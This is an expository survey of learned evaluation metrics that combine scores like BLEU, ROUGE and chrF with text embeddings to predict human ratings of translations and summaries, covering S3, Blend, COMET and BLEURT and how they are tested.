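# Learned evaluators that combine existing metrics with text embeddings to predict human ratings

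## Metrics, human ratings and how one is checked against the other

A learned evaluator is a statistical model that predicts how people would rate a machine-written text. Researchers fit it to texts that people have already rated, then use it instead of human raters on new texts. A combined metric is a learned evaluator whose inputs include the scores of older, simpler metrics, often together with a numerical representation of the text. Researchers have built such evaluators for translations, summaries, radiology reports, image captions and chatbot answers, usually because human rating takes so much labour. Lin (2004), in *ROUGE*, estimated that judging summaries at the scale of one evaluation campaign, on a few questions of language and content, would take over 3,000 hours.

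A candidate is the text that an evaluator scores. A reference is a text that a person wrote for the same input, such as a professional translation of a sentence. Reference-based metrics score a candidate by its similarity to the reference. Many of their errors occur because the reference is only one of many possible good answers.

### Word overlap and embeddings

BLEU, the most widely used metric in machine translation, counts n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. It measures precision, the share of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in the reference. As Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019) describe in *BERTScore*, each n-gram in the reference can match only once, BLEU counts matches over a whole test set, and it penalizes very short candidates, which could otherwise score well with a few safe words. The final score is usually a geometric average over n from 1 to 4. BLEU misses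 paraphrases. Against the reference "people like foreign cars", it scores "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars".

ROUGE, the standard metric for summaries, measures recall, the share of the reference's n-grams that the candidate reproduces. If the reference is "police killed the gunman", the candidates "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" each share one word pair with it ("the gunman"), so ROUGE-2, the version that counts pairs, gives both a score of one third. ROUGE-L, another variant, uses the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts, gaps allowed. It gives the first candidate 0.75 and the second 0.5, even though the second swaps killer and victim.

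The metric chrF compares runs of characters instead of words, so "kill" is scored as a close match for "killed". This helps in languages with many word endings. A synonym with a different spelling gets almost no credit.

BERTScore replaces exact matching with embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers with which a pretrained language model represents a word or a text, and similar meanings tend to get similar lists. BERTScore computes one embedding for each token (a word or a piece of a word), and the numbers depend on the surrounding sentence. It then pairs every reference token with the most similar candidate token and averages the similarities:

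R = (1/k) · Σᵢ maxⱼ (xᵢ · x̂ⱼ)

Here k is the number of reference tokens, and xᵢ and x̂ⱼ are the embeddings of the i-th reference token and the j-th candidate token, scaled to length 1. This formula gives a recall, the same calculation in the other direction gives a precision, and the usual score is the harmonic mean of the two. The score now gives appropriate credit in the imported cars example. But in a sentence of twenty tokens, a wrong dose or date is only one term in twenty, and its embedding may be close to that of the right one, so an error that a reader would call serious may barely change the score. BERTScore also contains no information about how people weigh one kind of error against another, which can only come from ratings.

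### How people rate text, and why they disagree

WMT, the yearly Conference on Machine Translation, has produced much of the rating data in this field. It began in 2006 with five-point scales for adequacy (how much of the meaning survives) and fluency, according to *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021). In 2017 its official method became direct assessment, in which a rater gives each candidate a single score from 0 to 100.

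Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) takes more work but provides more detail. A professional translator marks every error in the candidate and labels its category and severity, and a formula turns the marks into a score. Freitag and colleagues assign 5 points to a major error, 1 to a minor error, 0.1 to a minor punctuation error, and 25 to a passage too garbled for error marking. A sentence with one major mistranslation and two minor awkward phrases would score 7, on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 25. Most of the 2025 campaign used a compromise called Error Span Annotation, in which the rater marks errors and their severity without categories, then sets a slider from 0 to 100. According to Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, raters are told that 33 means flawed and 66 means good. Some campaigns now cut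 costs by having a language model mark errors beforehand, but *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) points out that validating all such methods still depends on human judgments.

Even trained raters with the same instructions differ in severity. Freitag and colleagues gave six professionals similar amounts of work from the same systems. The raters' average error scores varied by about 20% either side of the mean for English to German, and about 30% for Chinese to English. One rater hardly ever used the category for awkward style. WMT standardizes scores by subtracting each rater's mean and dividing by that rater's standard deviation, which corrects for differences in severity but not in taste.

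Raters' preferences also affect the scores. For the English–German test, linguists paraphrased an existing reference translation as freely as they could. Crowd workers, rating on a scale from 0 to 6, placed this human translation behind two of the seven machine systems. Professional translators using the same scale placed it ahead of all seven. Freitag and colleagues take this as support for the view that crowd workers favour literal translations, which are easier to rate.

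### The general form of a combined metric

Sellam, Das and Parikh (2020), in *BLEURT*, state the learning task compactly. Given many triples of reference, candidate and human rating, find the function of the two texts whose predictions have the smallest average squared distance from the ratings. Their evaluator, also called BLEURT, reads the texts directly. A combined metric puts other metrics in between:

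predicted rating = f(m₁, m₂, …, e)

where m₁, m₂ and so on are metric scores and e is an embedding. Each metric score and each coordinate of the embedding is a feature, one input number. The function f may be a weighted sum or a neural network; in either case the rated examples determine its weights.

An invented example with two metrics as features and no text embeddings shows the whole procedure. Four summaries each have a word-overlap score m₁, an embedding similarity m₂ and a human rating from 1 to 5. The model predicts the rating as a weighted sum, w₁m₁ + w₂m₂. The weights that minimize the sum of squared errors are about 2.1 and 4.0, which the table rounds to 2 and 4.

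| Candidate | m₁ | m₂ | Human rating | Predicted rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.80 | 5 | 4.4 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.85 | 4 | 3.6 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.50 | 3 | 3.0 |
| D | 0.30 | 0.65 | 2 | 3.2 |

For candidate A the prediction is 2 × 0.60 + 4 × 0.80 = 4.4.

Two statistics are the usual measures of how well such predictions agree with human ratings. Pearson's r measures how closely the points (predicted, human) follow a straight line. To calculate it, one subtracts the mean from each column, multiplies the two deviations for each candidate, and adds up the products. This total is then divided by the square root of the product of the two columns' sums of squared deviations. Here that gives 2.1 / √(1.15 × 5) = 0.88, where 1 means a perfect line and 0 means no linear relation.

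Kendall's tau depends only on order. The four candidates form six pairs. The predictions order five pairs as the human ratings do and reverse one, C and D. Tau is the number of agreements minus the number of reversals, divided by the number of pairs, which gives (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67. Either metric alone reverses two pairs and has a tau of 0.33, so the combination matches the human order more closely.

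Sellam and colleagues measured tau on single sentences from the 2017 WMT data and averaged it over seven languages translated into English. The average was 0.32 for a sentence-level BLEU, 0.40 for a version of chrF, 0.58 for the better of two versions of BERTScore, and 0.63 for BLEURT.

Dilanni and Deutsch (2025), in *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*, note that a few extreme scores can dominate Pearson's r, while tau penalizes ranking two nearly equal translations in the wrong order as heavily as ranking a terrible translation above a good one.

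### Held-out ratings

The figures of 0.88 and 0.67 overstate how well the toy model would predict new ratings, because they come from the same four ratings that set its weights. With two more features, the model would have four weights and could in general match all four ratings exactly, even if the ratings were random. Real embeddings carry the same risk. The smaller BERT model produces 768 coordinates per token, and Sellam and colleagues had only 5,360 rated examples to train on for the 2017 test.

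Researchers therefore split the ratings into three sets. They use the training set to fit the evaluator's weights, and the development set, also called the validation set, to choose which features to keep, which settings to use and when to stop training. The test set contains ratings they used in neither step, and ideally they use it only once.

In *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025) split human ratings by year to develop MetricX-25, an evaluator from Google. They trained it on direct assessments from 2015 to 2023 and MQM scores from 2020 to 2023, used the 2024 ratings to choose among saved versions of the model, and tested it by entering the 2025 competition. They also compare MetricX-25 with its predecessor on the 2024 ratings, which somewhat favours the new model because those ratings helped to select it. The 2025 competition was a stricter test, and its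 results surprised the organizers. For scoring single texts, Lavie and colleagues found chrF, BERTScore and a similar embedding metric, YiSi-1, in the top three groups, ahead of trained metrics that had led in recent years. They offer some analysis of this result but no settled explanation.

### Segment level and system level

At the segment level, an evaluator scores single texts, such as one sentence or one report. At the system level, researchers average the scores of all the candidates from each system and check whether the averages rank the systems as people do. Averaging cancels much of the noise in individual scores, so system-level agreement is usually higher. When Freitag and colleagues checked the metrics of the 2020 competition against MQM scores for English to German, the average tau was 0.64 at the system level and 0.23 at the segment level. A metric may therefore be good enough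 to choose between two translation systems but a poor guide to whether a particular translation is safe to use. The system-level figure is also uncertain because it rests on only seven systems, or 21 pairs.

Agreement between human raters is also lower on single segments than on whole systems. Two separate groups of professionals, one using MQM and the other a 0 to 6 scale, mostly agreed on the ranking of systems, but tau between their ratings of single segments was only about 0.5. An evaluator that reached a tau of 0.5 with either group would agree with it about as well as the other group did.

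Segment-level correlations also depend on which texts are compared. Dilanni and Deutsch tested an evaluator deliberately restricted to the source sentence. When they pooled all translations of all sentences, its r with MQM scores was 0.26, better than BERTScore's 0.20, probably because difficult sentences get worse translations from every system, so estimating difficulty predicts part of the rating. Its correlation was zero among translations of the same sentence, which are what a user has to choose between. They propose correlating the score differences between translations of the same source. *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report on a translation model, describes this as the official segment-level measure at WMT in 2026.

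### What an evaluator can overfit to

An evaluator overfits when it learns patterns that hold in its training data but not elsewhere. The standard example is a model that fits individual training examples, like the four-weight model that reproduces four random ratings. Testing on ordinary held-out ratings reveals this kind of overfitting, as long as the test texts are not also in the training data.

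Held-out ratings protect much less well against the habits of particular raters. Suppose crowd workers who prefer literal translations supply all the ratings, which are then split at random into training and test sets. An evaluator that has learned this preference will score better on the test set because of it. Only new raters or a different rating method can reveal the problem.

A learned evaluator may be less reliable on texts unlike those it was trained on. Sellam and colleagues warn that both the quality and the subject matter of texts can drift. As systems improve, an evaluator trained on ratings from 2015 may fail to tell the best systems of 2019 apart. *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026) tested metrics in an unusual domain, comparing them with expert MQM scores on 60 translations of Galen, the ancient Greek physician. BLEURT, which is trained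 on ratings, had the weakest correlation (r = 0.32), while BERTScore, which uses no ratings, reached 0.75. These results don't show that training on ratings is itself the problem, because COMET, a trained translation metric, reached 0.60, and with 60 texts many of the differences are uncertain.

A benchmark can also become less reliable when researchers repeatedly use it to choose between variants. If a team tests twenty equally good variants on the same test ratings, and chance shifts each measured correlation by about 0.02, the highest-scoring variant will on average look almost 0.04 better than it is, assuming the errors are independent. This happens even if no variant trained on the test set. The same bias builds up more slowly when a whole field reports its successes on one public collection of ratings.

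Optimising a system against an evaluator raises a different problem from the cases above, where the evaluator changes but the texts do not. The system produces many candidates and keeps those that a fixed evaluator scores highest. This also selects texts that the evaluator overrates, so even an evaluator that predicts ratings well on ordinary candidates can fail on the selected ones. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warns that its automatic ranking might favour systems that choose among their own drafts by such scores, and says that the human ranking will replace it.

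## The first combined metrics, from translation classifiers to the S3 summary score

Researchers began using machine learning to build translation metrics in 2001, and the evaluators from the first two decades are now mainly of historical interest. The evaluators below use metric scores as features but, unlike later translation networks, not the coordinates of an embedding. Their designers already had to decide whether human ratings were worth paying for and worried about texts better than any in the training data.

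### Human or machine?

The earliest of these evaluators used no human ratings. As Albrecht and Hwa recount in *A Re-examination of Machine Learning Approaches for Sentence-Level MT Evaluation* (2007), Corston-Oliver and colleagues trained a classifier in 2001 to tell human translations from machine translations, assuming that a good machine translation looks like a human one. No one had to label the translations by hand, since their source was already known.

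In 2004 Kulesza and Shieber turned such a classifier into a graded metric. They computed nine features from BLEU and word error rate (the number of word edits that turn the candidate into the reference, relative to length) and gave them to a support vector machine, which looks for the boundary that separates two classes by the widest margin. They scored each candidate by its distance from the boundary. They objected to fitting human ratings by regression because it would need many rated examples and the result might go out of date as translation systems changed.

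Albrecht and Hwa tested both objections. They used data from a 2003 Chinese–English translation evaluation run by NIST, the US standards institute. Six systems had each translated 919 sentences, and two judges had rated all 5,514 candidates from 1 to 5 for adequacy and fluency. Albrecht and Hwa trained a classifier and a regression model, both support vector machines, first with the nine old features and then with 53. The larger set included parts of METEOR (a word-matching metric that also accepts different forms of a word) and of ROUGE, matches between parse trees, and comparisons with a large body of English text. They trained the classifier on the machine translations and 3,676 human ones, without using the ratings.

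Classifiers that were better at recognising human text were not reliably better at judging translations. Among those with an accuracy near 80%, the correlation with human ratings (Spearman's ρ, which compares ranks) ranged from about 0.25 to 0.35. Going from nine features to 53 raised accuracy to almost 90% but lowered the correlation from 0.42 to 0.36. Some of the extra features probably helped identify machine translations but had little to do with their quality.

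The regression needed fewer ratings than Kulesza and Shieber had feared. With nine features, it nearly stopped improving after 1,000 rated examples, and with 53, it overtook METEOR after about 2,000. It also worked on data from other evaluations. Trained only on the 2003 Chinese data, it reached 0.31 on Chinese translations from 2002, 0.47 on Arabic ones and 0.60 on Chinese ones from 2004. It scored higher than BLEU, METEOR and a syntactic metric on all three sets, while the classifier scored lower than BLEU.

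The 0.60 correlation owes much to the wide differences in quality among the ten 2004 systems, which make a high correlation easier to get. Within single systems, the regression's correlation ranged from 0.24 to 0.58. The ordinary metrics also did badly on the system with 0.24, and a regression that combines them cannot recover information that none of them contains.

Albrecht and Hwa then left one system at a time out of the training data. Without the best 2003 system, the correlation on the 2004 translations fell from 0.60 to 0.57. Without the worst it rose to 0.62. Their explanation is that there are many ways to translate badly, so one bad system's errors say little about another's, while good translations resemble each other. The form of the model also plays a part. A support vector regression with a Gaussian kernel, the kind they used, predicts

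f(x) = b + Σᵢ αᵢ · exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²)

where x holds the features of the new candidate, xᵢ those of the i-th training example, and γ sets how quickly an example's influence fades with distance. Training determines b and the weights αᵢ. Far from all training examples the sum shrinks towards zero, and the prediction is simply b, whatever the candidate. A model that has seen no good translations therefore has little basis for scoring them.

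Image captioning later reused the human-or-machine design. *NNEval* (Sharif, White and colleagues, 2018) fed the scores of BLEU, METEOR and several caption metrics to a small neural network that learned to recognise human captions. It used human ratings only to decide when to stop training. Its tau with human ratings was 0.40, against 0.38 for the best existing metric. Its successor, *LCEval* (Sharif, White and colleagues, 2019), added more features, including syntactic ones, and reached 0.42 on a smaller test set, where NNEval had 0.40.

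### Blend

In translation, regression on ratings became the main approach, and the number of features grew. DPMFcomb, the best metric on average for translation into English at WMT in 2015 and 2016, combined 57 metrics. It was trained on 445,000 segments from campaigns in which raters ranked five translations of the same sentence. Such rankings show which translation is better but not whether any is good, and raters often disagreed on them.

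*Blend* (Ma, Graham and colleagues, 2017) kept the 57 metrics but replaced the rankings with direct assessments averaged over many raters. It fitted a support vector regression, which ignores errors below a set threshold and penalizes larger ones in proportion to their size. For each of six source languages, Ma and colleagues tested Blend on 560 rated translations from 2016 and trained it on the other 4,800 available. Blend used about a hundredth as much training data as DPMFcomb, and its average Pearson correlation for single segments was 0.641, against DPMFcomb's 0.633. Direct assessments may well be better training data, as Ma and colleagues argue, but the test ratings were also direct assessments, so Blend had the advantage of training on the kind of rating it had to predict.

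Most of the 57 metrics could be dropped with little loss. The 25 lexical metrics, which compare words and are variants of nine basic ones, reached a correlation of 0.632 on their own, 0.009 below the full set. The 17 syntactic metrics alone reached 0.564, and the 13 semantic ones 0.533. Adding four easily computed metrics to the lexical set raised its correlation to 0.640, 0.001 below the full set, and Ma and colleagues entered this 29-metric version in the 2017 competition.

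For English to Russian, there were only 500 rated sentences to train on. Twenty lexical metrics together scored 0.613, and adding CharacTer and BEER raised this to 0.675. BEER, the strongest metric in the combination, is itself a learned evaluator trained on much more data. It scored 0.666 on its own, just 0.009 below the full combination.

### How S3 works

In the same year, Peyrard, Botschen and Gurevych introduced a similar evaluator for summaries, S3 (the Supervised Summarization Scorer), in *Learning to Score System Summaries for Better Content Selection Evaluation*. S3 used a wider range of features than ROSE (2008), an earlier evaluator that was a weighted sum of ROUGE variants.

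Their ratings came from the summarization campaigns of the Text Analysis Conference (TAC) in 2008 and 2009. For each of 48 topics in 2008 and 44 in 2009, more than fifty systems summarized ten news articles in at most 100 words, and people wrote four reference summaries. Assessors gave every summary a responsiveness rating, which is an overall judgment from 1 to 5, and a Pyramid score, which measures content. As *Finding a Balanced Degree of Automation for Summary Evaluation* (2021) describes the Pyramid method, annotators list the facts in the references, weight each fact by the number of references that contain it, and add up the weights of the facts in the summary. They then divide this total by the highest total possible for a summary with the same number of facts.

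S3 has 20 features. Half of them compare the summary with the references:

- ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 recall, and ROUGE-L;
- ROUGE-WE, which gives partial credit for words with similar embeddings;
- a version of ROUGE that first replaces nouns and verbs with the general type of situation they describe;
- the similarity of the two texts' average word embeddings;
- the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence between their word frequencies.

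Another eight features compare the summary with the source articles, for instance by how often its words occur there, and two count repetition within the summary. S3 therefore uses embeddings only to compute similarity scores.

The JS divergence turns each text into a list of relative frequencies, p for the summary and q for the reference, and compares both with their average m = (p + q)/2:

JS = ½ Σ p log(p/m) + ½ Σ q log(q/m)

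The sums run over all words or, in a second version, over all word pairs. Two texts that use the same words equally often have a divergence of 0. With logarithms to base 2, texts with no words in common have a divergence of 1.

Peyrard and colleagues shifted the ratings so that every topic had the same mean, then trained a support vector regression to predict them from the features. They chose regression to keep the tool simple, though they note that learning to rank summaries might transfer better between topics, since even the adjusted ratings depend on the topic.

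They tested it by leave-one-out cross-validation, which trains on all but one part of the data, tests on that part, and repeats this for every part. They measured the summary-level correlation, (1/m) Σᵢ K(sᵢ, hᵢ), where m is now the number of topics, sᵢ and hᵢ are the evaluator's scores and the human ratings for all summaries of topic i, and K is a correlation such as Pearson's r. This measure therefore compares only summaries of the same articles.

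One version of S3 used all the features. The other, S3-best, used six: ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2, two versions of ROUGE-WE, and the JS divergence from the references for single words and for word pairs. The table compares S3-best with the best single metric on each measure.

| Ratings | Best single metric, r | S3-best, r | Best single metric, ρ | S3-best, ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 responsiveness | 0.704 (ROUGE-1) | 0.715 | 0.579 (ROUGE-1) | 0.595 |
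| 2008 Pyramid | 0.753 (JS, words) | 0.755 | 0.648 (JS, words) | 0.653 |
| 2009 responsiveness | 0.731 (ROUGE-L) | 0.739 | 0.586 (JS, pairs) | 0.595 |
| 2009 Pyramid | 0.833 (JS, words) | 0.843 | 0.729 (JS, words) | 0.732 |

S3-best came first in every row, but by 0.017 at most, and Peyrard and colleagues call the improvements undramatic. The improvements may also be slightly overstated, because they chose the six features after measuring each one on the same TAC data. The version with all features did worse than plain ROUGE-1 on the 2008 responsiveness ratings (r = 0.696). Peyrard and colleagues suggest that with more training data, the model might learn to ignore weak features by itself.

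The paper attributes the gain to complementary strengths. The JS divergence has high correlations but scores only 0.12 to 0.40 on the TAC data in Ndcg, a ranking measure that gives most weight to the top places, while ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 score about 0.9. This gap may have a simpler cause, which is the sort order. The best summaries have the lowest divergence, so sorting by the raw value puts the worst summary first, and the paper does not mention reversing the order. The correlations appear to be absolute values, which would hide the problem. If the order was not reversed, ROUGE and the JS divergence are more alike than the paper suggests, and combining them should bring only small gains.

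Peyrard and colleagues also trained S3 on German summaries of about 500 words, with ten topics and only five rated summaries for each. The JS divergence alone had a higher Pearson correlation than S3-best, 0.97 against 0.95. They fitted a separate model to the German ratings, so they did not test whether the English model transfers.

### Summaries better or worse than the rated ones

Peyrard and colleagues worried about the range of the TAC ratings, because the 2008 and 2009 systems rarely wrote excellent summaries and their bad ones often failed for uninteresting reasons, such as being empty. An evaluator fitted to these summaries should do well on similar ones, but it would also have to rate the better summaries of future systems accurately.

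To check this, they produced summaries across S3's whole scoring range. A genetic algorithm started with 100 summaries made of sentences from the source articles, swapped and recombined their sentences, and used the S3-best score to decide which summaries to keep. The final population ranged from nearly random summaries to ones close to the highest score the algorithm could find. For each of 15 topics from TAC-2009, they picked ten summaries evenly spaced by S3 rank, and two people rated them for responsiveness. The raters agreed well (Cohen's κ of 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). S3-best had a Pearson correlation of 0.73 with their ratings, about the same as on the original summaries. ROUGE-2 had a correlation of 0.69.

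This is better evidence than another split of the TAC ratings would have been. The algorithm was searching for high S3 scores, so if it had found many poor summaries that S3 overrates, the correlation should have dropped. But ten summaries ranging from random to near-optimal are easier to rank than ten good ones, and developers of newer systems need to compare good summaries. All the summaries also consisted of copied sentences, while later systems mostly write their own.

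Two years later, Peyrard's *Studying Summarization Evaluation Metrics in the Appropriate Scoring Range* (2019) reported that metrics that behave similarly on TAC summaries rank high-scoring summaries very differently. He argued that without human ratings of high-scoring summaries, nobody can know which metric to trust. *Metrics also Disagree in the Low Scoring Range*, by Bhandari, Gour and colleagues, repeated his experiments and found the same disagreement in any narrow range of scores, including low ones. They suspect that summaries of similar quality are hard to rank. If so, metrics are least dependable for comparing systems that are nearly equal, whether those systems are good or bad.

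### Later tests of S3

*MoverScore* (2019), which Peyrard co-wrote, did about as well as S3 on the TAC ratings, the data S3 was developed on, without being trained on any ratings. It measures how far the embeddings of the candidate's words would have to move to match those of the reference. Its main version had a higher correlation with the TAC ratings than S3-best in five of eight comparisons, for example 0.736 against 0.715 for responsiveness in 2008.

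S3 correlated well with human ratings of content in newer summaries. REALSumm contains Pyramid-style ratings of CNN and Daily Mail news summaries from 25 systems. *Finding a Balanced Degree of Automation for Summary Evaluation* reports that the Pyramid version of S3 had a summary-level correlation of 0.54 on this set, equal to METEOR and just above ROUGE-1 at 0.53. At the system level, S3 had a correlation of 0.86, compared with 0.84 for METEOR and 0.82 for ROUGE-1. On a set of very short summaries, METEOR was ahead of S3 by 0.01.

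The results were much worse in *SummEval* (2020), which used articles from the same news collection. Three experts rated summaries from 16 systems on four qualities. The table gives system-level tau for the version of S3 trained on responsiveness, for ROUGE-1, and for summary length.

| Quality | S3 | ROUGE-1 | Length alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | −0.01 | 0.25 | −0.03 |
| Consistency with the article | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.43 |
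| Fluency | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| Relevance | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.16 |

S3 was behind ROUGE-1 on all four and performed about as well as a word count would. *SummEval* notes that S3 scores rise with summary length and that S3, like several other metrics, gave its highest scores to systems that copy whole sentences. The system with the longest summaries also had the highest S3 score. The 100-word limit at TAC is a likely cause. Two of S3's main features are recall scores, which tend to rise as a summary gets longer. Under the limit, systems could gain little from length, so the training ratings included few long summaries that people disliked. *SummEval* had no limit, and average lengths ranged from about 50 to 115 words.

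*A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics using Resampling Methods* (2021) compared the two sets of ratings directly. In its significance tests, S3 was better than most other metrics on the REALSumm ratings but not on the *SummEval* ratings. The paper suggests that the difference comes from how the summaries were chosen. REALSumm deliberately included both high- and low-scoring summaries, which are easier to tell apart, while *SummEval* chose them at random, which is closer to real use. The raters also had different tasks, since REALSumm's raters checked for particular facts and *SummEval*'s judged overall relevance. These data cannot separate the two explanations. The system-level figures are also very uncertain because there are so few systems. For ROUGE-2 on the *SummEval* ratings, the 95% confidence interval for tau runs from −0.09 to 0.84.

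## Translation metrics that join BLEU-type scores with sentence embeddings

*Pairwise Neural Machine Translation Evaluation* (Guzmán, Joty and colleagues, 2015) describes a translation metric that takes both existing metrics' scores and embeddings as features. Blend and S3, which came two years later, predict ratings from scores alone. COMET, the best-known neural metric that followed, uses embeddings without the scores. In 2023, researchers added BLEU and chrF scores to COMET's inputs. This barely improved its correlation with human ratings but much improved its results on a test of error detection.

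### A network that chooses between two translations

WMT's human judgments in those years were rankings, like those used to train DPMFcomb, so Guzmán and colleagues trained a network to choose between two translations. Given both translations and a reference, it outputs the probability that people prefer the first.

Each text enters the network as two vectors. A neural parser produces the first, which has 25 numbers, while analysing the grammar of the sentence. The second has 50 numbers and is the average of the word embeddings, so it represents roughly what the sentence is about, regardless of word order.

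A hidden layer then compares the texts two at a time. It has three groups of four nodes. The group for the first candidate and the reference computes

h₁ᵣ = tanh(W₁ᵣ · [x₁; xᵣ] + b₁ᵣ)

where x₁ and xᵣ are the vectors of the two texts, [x₁; xᵣ] joins them end to end, and training determines W₁ᵣ and b₁ᵣ. The function tanh squeezes each result into the range from −1 to 1. A second group does the same for the second candidate and the reference. The third compares the two candidates with each other, since translations that are almost identical are probably about equally good.

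Scores from existing metrics skip this layer and go straight to the output:

p = σ(w · [h₁₂; h₁ᵣ; h₂ᵣ; m₁; m₂] + b)

m₁ and m₂ are the two candidates' metric scores, and σ turns the weighted sum into a probability. The metrics are BLEU, METEOR, NIST (a relative of BLEU that gives rare word sequences more weight) and TER (an edit distance between candidate and reference).

Guzmán and colleagues trained the network on WMT rankings from 2011, used 5,000 examples from 2013 to decide when to stop training, and tested it on the 2012 rankings of translations into English from four languages. Their version of Kendall's tau counts ties as disagreements.

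| Features | Average tau |
|---|---|
| BLEU alone | 0.185 |
| METEOR alone (best of the four metrics) | 0.236 |
| Grammar vectors alone | 0.101 |
| Word-embedding vectors alone | 0.100 |
| Four metrics | 0.271 |
| Four metrics + grammar vectors | 0.285 |
| Four metrics + word-embedding vectors | 0.291 |
| Four metrics + both | 0.297 |

On their own, the embeddings do little more than half as well as BLEU, yet they add 0.026 to a strong combination of four metrics. Selecting features by their individual correlations would have excluded them. Larger embeddings, with 300 or 400 dimensions, mostly do better alone but raise the full combination by 0.002 at most.

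Without the hidden layer, the same inputs still reached 0.291, preserving about 0.020 of the 0.026 gain. The network is then a weighted sum of its inputs, which cannot measure how similar two vectors are because that requires multiplying their coordinates or taking absolute differences. This part of the gain must therefore come from the candidates' own vectors, which may reveal ungrammatical or odd text regardless of the reference. Comparing embeddings accounts for at most the remaining 0.006.

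The components of BLEU were also more useful than the finished score, which condenses them into one number and discards information that a trained network can use. When the network received the n-gram precisions, match counts, text lengths and brevity penalty as separate features, together with both kinds of vector, tau was 0.26. When the single BLEU score replaced these components, tau was 0.24.

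DiscoTK had the best earlier result on the 2012 data, a tau of 0.305, using more than 20 metrics, many of them slow to compute. The pairwise network came close with four metrics. It can only compare translations, however, and turning its choices into a score for a single translation lowered tau slightly.

### How COMET works

*COMET* (Rei, Stewart and colleagues, 2020) drops the metric scores. It was developed at the translation company Unbabel and scores one candidate translation, given the source sentence and a reference. Its regression version works in five steps.

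1. An encoder called XLM-RoBERTa reads the source, the candidate and the reference separately. It is a language model pretrained to fill in hidden words in text from many languages. Every one of its layers gives an embedding for each token.
2. A pooling step takes a weighted average over the layers, with weights that COMET learns, and then a plain average over the tokens. This leaves one vector per text: s for the source, h for the candidate and r for the reference.
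3. COMET combines the three vectors into one long vector, x = [h; r; h⊙s; h⊙r; |h−s|; |h−r|], where ⊙ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate.
4. A feed-forward regressor, a small neural network, turns x into one predicted score.
5. Training minimizes the average squared difference between the predictions and the human scores. During the first pass through the data only the regressor changes. After that the encoder changes too, in smaller steps, so that it keeps what it learned in pretraining.

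An invented example with two coordinates shows why the third step is useful. If h = (0.5, −0.2) and r = (0.4, 0.6), then h⊙r = (0.20, −0.12) and |h−r| = (0.1, 0.8). The features now capture that the candidate and the reference nearly agree on the first coordinate and clearly differ on the second. Even a weighted sum of these features can respond to a mismatch with the reference, which the flat version of the pairwise network could not do. COMET took this set of combinations from RUSE, a 2018 metric.

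The source vector s is used only in combination with other vectors. Adding it as a separate input improved results for 8 of 18 language pairs, with an average gain of only 0.0009 in those pairs. Rei and colleagues suspect that the encoder aligns different languages poorly, so that most of the useful information comes from the reference.

COMET has three versions, each trained on a different kind of human judgment. COMET-HTER predicts how much editing a candidate needs and was trained on 173,000 examples of translations corrected by people. COMET-MQM was trained on 12,000 customer-support messages with MQM scores. COMET-RANK has a different final stage and was trained on pairs of translations of the same sentence. Its training moves the better translation's vector closer to the source and the reference than the worse translation's vector.

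On the 2019 WMT data, the average tau over eight languages translated from English was 0.36 for BLEU, 0.45 for chrF and 0.50 for BERTScore with the same encoder as COMET. COMET-HTER also reached 0.50, COMET-MQM 0.52 and COMET-RANK 0.59. As with Blend, the highest-scoring metric had been trained on the kind of judgment used in the test. COMET-MQM's result is more surprising because it had a fourteenth as many training examples as COMET-HTER. Their training sets also differ in languages and subject matter, so the gap may not come from the MQM scores themselves. For Gujarati and Kazakh, COMET-HTER and COMET-MQM both did worse than BERTScore, which uses no ratings.

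### Metric scores as training targets in BLEURT

BLEURT, which also came out in 2020, uses the older metrics only during training. It runs the reference and the candidate through the language model BERT together and predicts the rating from one summary vector. Because human ratings were scarce, Sellam and colleagues added a training stage before the one that used ratings.

BLEURT is a BERT model that was trained first on synthetic data and then on human ratings. The synthetic data paired 1.8 million Wikipedia passages with about 6.5 million altered copies. Some copies had words replaced by BERT's guesses, some were translated into another language and back, and some had words removed at random. From each pair of texts, the model learned to predict nine signals, including BLEU, ROUGE, BERTScore and the probability that one text logically follows from the other.

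A learned evaluator can use BLEU as an input feature or as a training target. As a feature, BLEU gives the evaluator the candidate's exact overlap with the reference. A network trained to estimate BLEU must instead infer the overlap from the texts, and it may miss a single changed digit. However, the finished evaluator doesn't depend on BLEU's weaknesses when it scores a text.

The extra stage raised BLEURT's average tau on the 2017 data from 0.60 to 0.63. It mattered more when the test translations were better than the training ones, which Sellam and colleagues simulated by keeping mostly low-rated translations for training and high-rated ones for testing. Without the extra stage, BLEURT fell below BERTScore under moderate skew and below a sentence-level BLEU under stronger skew. With it, BLEURT fell behind these metrics only in the most extreme split, which kept 11.9% of the training examples.

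When Sellam and colleagues tested the signals separately, BERTScore, logical entailment and the back-translation scores improved the result on the 2017 ratings, while BLEU and ROUGE made it worse. The researchers kept BLEU and ROUGE in case the two metrics proved useful on later tasks.

### Three ways to give COMET the scores of BLEU and chrF

COMET often overlooks wrong numbers and names, according to earlier studies cited by Glushkova, Zerva and Martins (2023) in *BLEU Meets COMET*. This is probably because COMET, like BERTScore, averages over all tokens, so a single wrong one has little effect on the score. BLEU and chrF generally agree less well with human raters, but a changed number usually reduces a candidate's matches with the reference. Glushkova and colleagues tried three ways of combining the two kinds of metric.

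The simplest combined metric is an ensemble, a weighted average of standardized BLEU, chrF and COMET scores. The weights were chosen to give the highest tau on a development set. COMET received 0.930, chrF 0.045 and BLEU 0.025. These weights are the same for every sentence, even if overlap with the reference is more informative for some sentences than for others.

The second version adds the BLEU and chrF scores to COMET's regressor as two extra features, so the network can learn when to use them. Two scores could easily have too little influence among the thousands of numbers the regressor otherwise works with, so Glushkova and colleagues inserted a bottleneck, a narrow layer of 64 numbers, between two of its layers and combined the scores with the text information there. Of the four widths they tried, 64 was the best on the development set.

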